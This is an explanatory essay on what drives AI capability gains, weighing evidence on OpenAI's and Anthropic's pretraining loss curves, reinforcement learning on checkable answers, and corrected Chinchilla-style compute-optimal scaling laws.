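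Pachocki concedes that the floor is also unknown. Hoffmann's law put the irreducible loss on DeepMind's text at 1.69 nats, but no one knows the figure for OpenAI's code. If it were 0.30, OpenAI would have removed a third of the removable loss since GPT-3.5. If it were 0.60, the share would be 59%, and the remaining hundredths would matter much more, because a small improvement in loss near the floor could correspond to a large jump in ability.

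### A sharp break in early 2026

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined how fast the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had been falling, using data on 13 models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out a further internal model. The best breakpoint fell in February 2026. Loss declined by about 0.022 nats a year before it and by about 0.156 nats a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast.

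The factor of seven depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

A straight line also fits the earlier years badly. At 0.022 nats a year, the loss would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and early 2026, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had already lowered it by about 0.08 by March 2023. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2.

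So the history looks more like an early drop, a long plateau and a second, larger drop. The second drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining had run out of gains. Raschka (2026) drew this conclusion in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, on the day OpenAI published the figures. But the plateau weakens the claim that pretraining drove progress throughout. OpenAI's models became far more capable between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and thezvi credits almost all of the company's progress in those years to post-training and reasoning.

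### Could the break be an artifact?

Several critics doubt that the curve measures what it appears to. GPT-4o introduced a different tokenizer from the one GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used, and thezvi passes on a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict.

If the new vocabulary needed 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, and a model that scored 0.91 would have improved by about 0.05 in the old units. Without a correction, the plateau after GPT-4 would look flatter than it was. Pretraining would have improved more steadily than the chart suggests, and the acceleration in 2026 would be smaller. The tokenizer change would not explain the fall within 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers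 again.

The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, but this affects the loss values more than the comparisons between models. All 13 models predict the same code, so an unusually difficult file raises all their losses together. Sampling noise could easily obscure the small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but it is unlikely to explain the drop of 0.15 nats from GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76. A small sample could still be unrepresentative, for example if much of it came from one kind of software.

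The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible. One of Ord's criticisms is that the test set consists of code, and recent models have trained more heavily on it. A developer who shifts training from general text to code will get a lower loss on code, even if the model is no better at anything else. Raschka, who reads the series favorably, also mentions the amount of code in the training mix as a likely source of gains.

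Some evidence on this point comes from outside OpenAI. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models whose developers had also published the base models. The models had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using three datasets for each. All the text was newer than the models' training data, and Ivanov corrected for differences between tokenizers.

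The losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, so a model that predicted code well usually predicted other text well too. Ivanov then used a linear formula with just the base model's loss and the release date to predict each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined scale for many benchmarks. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, and the choice of mixture made little difference.

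This is the best available support for treating loss as a measure of general ability, and it weakens Ord's objection without removing it. All the models in the study have public parameters, and Ivanov is unsure whether the main results apply to closed models such as OpenAI's. Even if results on code and general text usually improve together, a single company could have shifted its training toward code at a time that skewed the comparison. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the same 13 losses on a fixed set of ordinary prose.

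The formula includes the release date, so its accuracy is not due to loss alone. The date stands in for whatever improved over time at a given loss, including post-training.

According to METR's reading, reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. Before 2026, Anthropic's loss kept declining while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their values are not directly comparable. Even so, the broadly similar pattern at a second laboratory makes a pure measurement error at OpenAI less likely.

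### Why capability scores did not jump as well

If loss tracks intelligence, a sevenfold acceleration in loss improvement should show up in tests of ability. METR found no break in the trend at the corresponding time in either the ECI or its own capability index. This is a more serious problem for Pachocki's argument than the tokenizer or the size of the test set.

In a research note of December 5, 2026, three METR researchers suggested as an explanation that models may differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that gets more out of a long chain of reasoning can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model has barely improved. Models can write at length on both indices, so both would reflect such gains. According to the note, the balance between the two abilities has varied over time across OpenAI's models.

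On this account, better reasoning could have kept the scores rising while loss plateaued, and better base models could have supplied some of the gains in 2026. The indices would then rise steadily even as the source of the gains changed. This would preserve the link between loss and ability, but it would also mean that a large improvement in pretraining can occur without visibly accelerating the overall scores, presumably because progress from reasoning slowed. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, and its research notes get less review than its reports.

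A supporter of Pachocki could answer that benchmarks are the wrong measure. The solutions to open mathematical problems came with the model at 0.76, and an average over many existing tests gives such results little weight. This is a fair reply, but it offers an impressive anecdote rather than a measured relationship between loss and capability.

### Size, data, compute or better methods

Even if every measurement is sound, the series does not show that larger models caused the fall. Pachocki's argument concerns better predictors, and a developer can obtain one in several ways. Hoffmann's law shows how much freedom there is. Starting from Chinchilla, a fall of 0.069 nats could come from:

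- three times the parameters and three times the tokens
- the same parameters and about seven times the tokens
- the same tokens and about 180 times the parameters
- the same parameters and tokens, with methods good enough to make the compute go nine times as far

Someone who saw only the loss before and after could not tell which of these had happened. Only the 180-fold enlargement looks far-fetched. (The law describes losses on DeepMind's text, so one cannot insert OpenAI's figures for code and solve for the size of its models.)

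OpenAI's known history suggests that the break had a mixture of causes. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that it has an ordinary explanation, which METR should have included. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman, the company's president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had a backlog of better methods and far more computing power than its last successful run had used, so it could quickly carry out a series of larger runs. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, enough time for a major training run of three to four months.

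gw does not claim to have proved this and offers it as the hypothesis that others should have to beat. It fits the other evidence well. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports that Brockman described GPT-5.5, too, as the result of a two-year research effort. Anthropic's steadier curve also makes sense if the plateau was a problem specific to OpenAI. A company that had no such trouble would have had less catching up to do.

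If this account is right, extending the 2026 rate far into the future would be a mistake, because a company can clear a backlog only once. Research methods would also account for much of the progress. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally and quoted by thezvi, likewise thinks much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than just having more of it.

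More disclosure would narrow the possible explanations for the fall in loss. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of release date. If the older and newer models lay on one smooth curve, extra compute could explain the fall. If the newer models lay well below the older models' curve, better methods or data must have contributed. The plot would still not isolate the effect of model size. In the table for Chinchilla, models with 70 billion and 210 billion parameters have losses within 0.006 nats of each other at the same compute. Isolating the effect of size would also require each model's parameter count and number of training tokens.

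GPT-4.5 is the closest thing in the series to a test of size. thezvi treats it as the exception to the plateau and attributes its improvement to its larger size. Its loss is similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. A larger model, presumably with a larger training budget, thus seems to have reached this lower loss well before OpenAI's other models, which supports the view that scaling still improves models. But the published series doesn't include either model's parameter count, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.5 matched that loss with a model just as large or with a smaller one and two more years of research.

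## The case that post-training and longer reasoning matter more

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, predicted text better than any earlier OpenAI model, but it scored worse on a broad set of tests than o1, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier. OpenAI had trained o1, a reasoning model, to write out a long chain of working before it answers. The base model of o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o and a clearly higher loss than GPT-4.5.

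The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, the AECI, which Kaplan used in December 2026 to argue that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures:

| Model | Released | Base-model loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
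| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable. Anthropic also tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's models at public settings. This could distort comparisons between the two companies' models, but it would hardly affect comparisons among OpenAI's four models.

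GPT-4.5, which had a larger base model and a lower loss than GPT-4o, scored ten points higher. The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored about fifteen and 22 points above GPT-4o, with almost no change in loss. This is the closest thing in the public record to an early test of a larger model against more reasoning, and reasoning produced clearly larger gains. But GPT-4.5 never received the training that made o1 a reasoning model, and a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 might have beaten o3. The comparison shows that reasoning helped more at the time, but it doesn't show that the larger base was useless.

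*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. People who hold the third position go further and argue that most recent gains came from what developers do after pretraining.

### How reinforcement learning on checkable answers works

Pretraining teaches a model to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. The method suits tasks where a program can check the result, for example by comparing a final number with the known answer or running code against tests.

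*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) starts from a common version of the method. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and each attempt receives a score. The algorithm subtracts the average of the 16 scores from each one. The difference, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in that attempt.

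Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes every token in the four right attempts more probable, including steps that contributed nothing. Over thousands of problems, the effects on those steps largely cancel out, while habits that lead to right answers grow stronger. If checking its work or starting again with another method leads to more right answers, the model will do it more often, without anyone having to show it how.

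Reinforcement learning needs a starting model that already succeeds sometimes. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, while a model that solves it 0.1% of the time has a chance of under 2%.

### What longer reasoning buys and costs

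A transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, which limits how much it can do before giving an immediate answer. Writing out intermediate results gives it more computation and lets it use those results in later steps. Khatri and colleagues allowed 12,288 tokens of reasoning per answer in most of their experiments and 32,768 in some.

Longer reasoning takes much more compute per answer. A dense model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters needs about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP for a 500-token answer. If it first writes 12,288 tokens of reasoning, it needs 1.8 × 10¹⁵, about 26 times as much. A model with three times the parameters could give the short answer for 2.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, but if its training data also tripled, training it would take an extra 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reasoning therefore uses less compute in total until users have asked about three billion questions, a number that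 a popular chatbot will reach but a research group with a few hard problems will not. Beyond that point the larger model uses less, provided that its short answers are as good.

The gains from spending more per question can also run out quickly. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article about GPT-5.2, reports results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles designed to resist memorization. GPT-5.2 Thinking, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 52.9% of them at $1.90 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle, a gain of 1.3 percentage points for about eight times the price. The previous version, GPT-5.1 Thinking, solved only 17.6% and cost more per puzzle than GPT-5.2, according to the article. On this test, at least, better training mattered far more than a larger budget for each question.

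### How returns to reinforcement learning scale

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying what a developer gets for extra reinforcement learning. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they measured its average success rate on 1,000 problems that they had held back. The success rate, R, followed an S-shaped curve as compute, C, increased:

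R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the success rate is halfway between R₀ and A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The ceiling for their best recipe was 0.61. With illustrative values of 0.30 for R₀, 4,000 GPU-hours for C_mid and 1 for B, the success rate would be 0.455 after 4,000 GPU-hours, 0.548 after 16,000 and 0.598 after 100,000. The fourfold increase in compute adds about nine percentage points, and the roughly sixfold increase after it adds only about five.

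Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. They also found that some choices raise the ceiling while others only help a model approach it faster. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, whereas several popular techniques changed little except the speed. A larger model, a mixture of experts, had a substantially higher ceiling. If the fitted curve holds, no amount of extra compute would take the 8-billion-parameter model past its ceiling on these problems, so the developer would need a better method or a better base model.

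Such curves can't forecast very far ahead. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that forecasts are highly reliable in mathematics up to about twice the compute used to fit the curve, and less reliable in coding and planning. Most training runs stop well before the ceiling becomes visible. In that range, a simpler rule fits just as well: each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

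The simpler rule helps explain why progress was so fast at first. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Starting from 3.75%, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only about a third. A second tenfold increase would bring reinforcement learning to almost four times the compute used for pretraining. Unless methods improve, gains like those of 2024 will require much more additional compute once the two stages use about the same amount.

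### Ivanov's estimate of progress at a fixed loss

The comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 covers one company and less than a year. Ivanov estimated how much open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, improved without better base models. The 19 models in the estimate come from several companies and span 18 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro is missing because it was too large for Ivanov's machine.

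Written out, Ivanov's linear formula is:

ECI = a + b × base-model loss + c × release date

The important number is c, which is how much higher the newer of two models would score if they were released a year apart and their base models had the same loss. The estimate was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0.

Ivanov then estimated how fast the best open models were improving overall, using Epoch AI's method for measuring the trend among record-setting models. The method gives 16.6 points a year when closed models are included and 13.3 for open reasoning models alone, with a 90% interval of 11.6 to 14.9 for the latter. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

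If base models had stopped improving, open reasoning models would still have advanced about half as fast as they did. Ivanov was interested in OpenAI's proposal to slow AI development by capping loss. If the result carries over to closed models, such a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

In Ivanov's checks, simple changes to the method changed the estimate little. Restricting the data to a single laboratory could change it more, but 52% stayed within the error bars. The interval is still wide, as expected with 19 models. The division also mixes two groups, since c describes all 19 models and the 13.3 points describe only the record-setters.

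The remaining 6.4 points a year were associated with lower loss, which can come from more text or better methods as well as from larger models. Even if Ivanov's estimate is exactly right, greater size accounts for only part of this smaller share of the yearly gain.

### Whether closed models follow the same pattern

Ivanov calls it "far from given" that the result applies to closed models. OpenAI's loss plateaued for a long time between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which allows a rough test. Epoch AI gives o1, released in December 2024, an ECI of 142.7. GPT-5.2, released almost exactly a year later, scores 152.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That is a gain of 9.4 points in a year at nearly constant loss, somewhat more than Ivanov's 6.9. The scores are uncertain enough that the true gain could be anywhere from 5 to 16 points, so the two estimates are compatible.

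Progress at fixed loss was much faster when reasoning models were new. The AECI rose by 22 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, and by 10.5 points in the eight months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The AECI is on a different scale from the public ECI and, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Ivanov's sample doesn't capture the introduction of reasoning, because all 19 models in it are reasoning models, so 52% is probably too low for closed models in 2024 and early 2025.

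This estimate may be too high for periods when pretraining is going well. A company whose base models have stopped improving has a strong reason to put its best people and most of its spare compute into post-training, and OpenAI's year of progress at fixed loss may reflect that.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, cites the timing of capability gains as further evidence for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. This is what one would expect if both companies adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning and Anthropic did so later. The usual explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that coding agents had begun to speed up AI research, but nobody gives that explanation for OpenAI's,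 which happened when agents were still too weak.

This is a good argument against treating the two accelerations as unrelated. It is a weaker argument against pretraining as the cause, because Anthropic's base models were also improving. Their loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the timing fits both explanations.

### What the release date stands in for

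Ivanov's formula includes a model's release date but has no term for post-training, so the date term would reflect many of the changes developers made between January 2025 and July 2026. They did more reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer, as the third position holds. They may also have improved their pretraining data in ways that hardly affect average loss, trained more on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, or used distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs.

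Distillation is a particular problem for the inference. If an open model learned from the answers of a closed model with a much better base, its score would rise while its own base model's loss stayed the same. The formula would count this gain as progress without better pretraining, even though better pretraining elsewhere helped produce it. If every base model in the industry stopped improving, there would be no such source of gains.

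Measurement error probably pushes the estimate up as well. Average loss on nine datasets is only a rough measure of a base model's quality, and a regression tends to underestimate the effect of a cause that is measured with noise. Because base models improved over the same months, part of their effect is counted as an effect of release date.

Model size could bias c in the opposite direction. As methods improve, a newer model can match an older one's loss with fewer parameters. If size helps in ways that loss does not capture, as Google's experiment with PaLM 2 suggested, then the newer model is at a disadvantage and the estimate of c is too low. The sizes of all 19 models are public, so it would be easy to test this by adding parameter count to the formula, though with so few models the result might be unclear.

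52% is a reasonable estimate of how fast open models improved for reasons that base-model loss does not capture. As an estimate of post-training's contribution alone, it is more likely too high than too low.

### Whether reinforcement learning needs a stronger base model

Supporters of pretraining argue that post-training depends on what pretraining has put into the model, an argument that would hold even if 52% were exactly right. Raschka describes pretraining as the source of a model's knowledge and post-training as what lets the model access it. Pachocki similarly regards most other methods as ways to harness what pretraining produces. Ivanov's formula cannot test this, because it adds the same 6.9 points a year whether the base model is strong or weak. If reinforcement learning works better on stronger bases, then freezing the base models would also slow the gains from post-training.

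The cleanest evidence comes from chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models (5 million to 1 billion parameters) on records of human games. They fine-tuned the models on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. Chess required little enough compute that they could try 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and moves are easy to check.

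They summarized the results in a single law:

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the success rate on a single attempt, L is the pretraining loss, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of compute. The first term is the success rate at C_ref, and g is the number of points that each tenfold increase in C adds.

Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and the ranking by loss closely matched the ranking by final success (the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value). Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning. Having more parameters sped up improvement too, but by less.

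The researchers found a similar pattern outside chess. They took 14 snapshots of a 1-billion-parameter model at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens into its training, which used mostly mathematical text, and applied the same reinforcement learning to each. Later snapshots improved faster and ended up better at mathematics.

Reinforcement learning also did less to expand the range of puzzles a model could solve at all. It clearly raised the success rate on a single attempt, but when the larger models had 16 attempts, their chance of solving a puzzle at least once hardly changed, and extra pretraining often helped more. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

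The same study gives the third position some support. The best share of the total budget for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Once the base model was good enough, extra pretraining helped less. But these models are thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, so the percentages themselves are little guide to how OpenAI or Anthropic should divide their training budgets.

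Experiments that varied model size have had mixed results. *Technical Report* (2025), on training models to write code in the Q programming language, found that reinforcement learning usually made a 1.5-billion-parameter model slightly worse, while it improved larger models. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family finished reinforcement learning with lower error on mathematics. However, larger models usually start out better, so their lower final error doesn't show that they learned more from the training.

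*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) separates the effect of model size from that of pretraining data. A model with 4 billion parameters scored higher than one with 1 billion both before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, but it gained no more from the training. Adding mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain. Together with the chess result, this suggests that how much a base model gains from reinforcement learning depends mainly on its exposure to relevant material. The reply therefore supports pretraining more strongly than it supports larger models.

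Today's leading base models may already have had enough of that exposure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher. They base this on judgment rather than an experiment, and say it is unclear to what extent further post-training depends on better base models.

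Anthropic's latest figures do not show whether better base models or other improvements contribute more to capability. An internal model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8 on the AECI. Fable 5.2, a later model with nearly the same loss, scored 179.4, and an unreleased model from November with a loss of 0.225 scored 186.3. The gain was larger when the base model improved, at 6.9 points compared with 3.6, but other improvements were made in the meantime, including in reinforcement learning, and their effect cannot be separated from that of the base model using these scores.

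## Whether the compute-optimal ratio applies to models trained today

The rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter comes from experiments that DeepMind ran before March 2022. If today's models are trained on too little text for their size, as Gopher was, then tripling their parameters is a poor use of compute. If they are trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, extra parameters should help a good deal. Researchers have since rechecked DeepMind's result, corrected its best-known formula and accounted for the compute needed to run a model, which the original work left out. The advice to grow parameters and tokens at about the same rate has mostly held up. Many of the largest models still have roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, but the ratio for small models is very different.

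### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan's rule to a learning-rate schedule that was too long for most of the runs. They showed that such a schedule raises the loss, but did not show that it changes the best split between parameters and tokens. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, 2024) tested this explanation and found that it accounts for very little of the discrepancy. They reproduced Kaplan's result and then fixed one suspected fault at a time, using more than 900 training runs, models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, and two collections of web text.

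The table gives the exponent a in N ∝ C^a after each fix. Kaplan's own value was 0.88, or 0.73 when adjusted for batch size.

| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and optimizer by model size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

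The biggest correction is to count the compute used by the network's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues left out. This layer turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It accounts for about 10% of the compute in a large model but about 90% in the smallest models. Leaving it out made the best models for small budgets look much smaller than they were, so the best size seemed to rise steeply as budgets grew.

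Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In Kaplan's setup it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size. At small budgets, the best run would have ended during warmup or soon after, so small models had to train on extra tokens to get past it. This again made low budgets seem to favor tiny models.

Learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues suspected, explains little of the difference between their exponent and Kaplan's. The best runs at these budgets used fewer than 10 billion tokens, so the learning rate had barely begun to fall under Kaplan's long schedule. Matching the decay to each run lowered the loss substantially but moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The final setup matched Hoffmann's exponent without any decay.

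The last fault was the batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between adjustments to its parameters. Kaplan's was about 524,000 tokens, which left the best small models with only a few hundred adjustments. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) fitted a scaling law that treats the batch size and the number of adjustments separately. The best batch for a run of D tokens is about 0.67 × D^0.57 tokens, regardless of model size. By this formula, Kaplan's batch suits a run of 26 billion tokens and is about six times too large for a run of one billion. If developers always choose the best batch, Schaipp's law reduces to Hoffmann's form. A poorly chosen batch size can therefore lead an experiment to the wrong ratio, but batch size isn't a separate reason to change the ratio.

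*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. There are three ways to count the parameters of DeepMind's models, which differ by up to 15%, and the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter under all three. But subtracting the same number of parameters from every model makes large budgets appear to need fewer tokens per parameter, which was Kaplan's mistake. The paper also cites Pearce and Song, who traced part of the disagreement to the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers. Kaplan had left this table out of the parameter count, N, as well.

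All of these faults are worst in small models, and most of Kaplan's models were small. Porian and colleagues recovered Hoffmann's exponent using models of at most a billion parameters, so small scale alone doesn't explain the error. Kaplan and colleagues tuned their small models badly and miscounted the compute, and extrapolating the resulting power law extended the error to models the size of GPT-3.

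### A corrected law, and Gopher again

Hoffmann's formula had a fault of its own. A group at Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the sizes, compute and losses of about 240 of DeepMind's runs from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart. Fitting the same formula to these runs gave different values:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

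The original fit was poor because the fitting program stopped too early, as DeepMind's researchers later confirmed. They had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the values small enough to meet the program's stopping condition. The paper then rounded the exponent for tokens from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the token penalty by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

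The old formula, from Hoffmann's third method, gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicted the other two methods in the same paper. The refit gives about 20. For the compute that DeepMind reported for Gopher, the refit gives an optimal size of about 72 billion parameters, while Hoffmann's third method gave 40 billion.

Gopher's predicted loss is now 2.000:

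- unpredictability of the text: 1.817
- parameter penalty: 0.050
- token penalty: 0.132

Tripling Gopher's parameters lowers the loss by 0.016 nats, the same as in the earlier estimate, while tripling its tokens lowers it by 0.044, down from 0.067. The 2022 conclusion still holds in a weaker form, since tripling the tokens lowers the loss nearly three times as much as tripling the parameters, instead of four times.

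The refit undermines two other calculations more seriously. Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher shrinks from 0.057 nats to 0.026, but its actual test scores are unchanged. Either a few hundredths of a nat improve ability even more than the old law implied, or more of Chinchilla's lead came from its better optimizer and other improvements in technique.

The refit also changes the best use of nine times Chinchilla's compute. Under the original law, keeping the model at 70 billion parameters and training it on nine times the tokens was slightly better than tripling both parameters and tokens. Under the refit, tripling both lowers the loss by 0.051 nats, compared with 0.042 for nine times the tokens. This strengthens the case for larger models, because the main formula that supported staying at 70 billion parameters was the product of a fitting error.

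Small departures from the compute-optimal ratio raise the loss only slightly. Halving Chinchilla's parameters and doubling its tokens, to 80 tokens per parameter, would raise its predicted loss by 0.005 nats. Doubling its parameters and halving its tokens, to five tokens per parameter, would raise the predicted loss by 0.004 nats. Either change is equivalent to wasting about 15% of the training compute. At 320 tokens per parameter, about half the compute is wasted.

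### How much the best ratio varies

Researchers have repeated DeepMind's experiment on many kinds of data. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects the published exponents relating the best model size to compute. Apart from Kaplan's, those for ordinary transformers on web text range from 0.45 to 0.58, which means that with nine times the compute, the best model would be 2.7 to 3.6 times larger. The estimates of how fast models should grow are thus fairly consistent, though estimates of the best size for a given budget vary more.

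One cause of the trouble is Hoffmann's second method, which finds the best model size for each compute budget by fitting a parabola to the losses. The method can err because the real curve is not quite a parabola and experimenters often test sizes mostly on one side of the minimum. Meta used it to plan Llama 3, and Czech and colleagues calculate that it overestimated the best number of tokens for the largest model by about 60%. The best model for that budget would have been about 1.6 times larger than the method suggested. But the mistake wasted only 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million, because the loss changes little near the minimum.

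Data quality seems to matter more, but the evidence conflicts. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that better text calls for larger models trained on fewer tokens per parameter. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) found something closer to the opposite in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They made 23 datasets from the same web crawl by filtering, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite the text, and trained over 2,000 models on them. In one series of filters, the exponent for parameters fell from 0.48 to about 0.30 once they removed offensive pages, and stayed near that level with further filtering. At 0.30, nine times the compute calls for a model only about twice as large.

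When this study's fitted laws are extrapolated to the compute used to train Llama 3's largest model, the compute-optimal ratio varies by a factor of up to 182 between datasets. That is about 4,000 times the compute the study would have needed to train its largest model (8 billion parameters) for its longest run (200 billion tokens). One of the fitted laws also has an irreducible loss of 0.05 nats, which would implausibly make web text almost perfectly predictable. The study gives good reason to measure the ratio separately for each dataset, but the factor of 182 is probably far too large.

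Another group questions the formula itself. Hoffmann's law adds the two penalties, so an extra billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount however much text the model has seen. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, measured how the loss changes across two large collections of runs and found that parameters help more when there is more text. They capture this with one additional exponent:

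L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The new law is the same as Hoffmann's when k is 1. k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on the paper's two main collections of runs, and much closer to 1 on DeepMind's original runs. The new law predicted held-out runs more accurately than Hoffmann's, especially for models with very many or very few tokens per parameter.

The compute-optimal ratio falls as compute grows on one of the collections and rises on the other, but the difference is modest over the range that matters to a developer. With nine times the compute, the best model size is about 3.3 times larger on the first collection and about 2.8 times larger on the second. The difference becomes large only after many such increases in compute.

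The predicted losses are less certain than any of these exponents. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for other curves that fit four published sets of runs at least as well as the standard method's curve. When extended to 300 times the largest run's compute, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of this spread comes from poor optimization, which better software can fix, but on synthetic data even two nearly perfect fits differed by a factor of 75.

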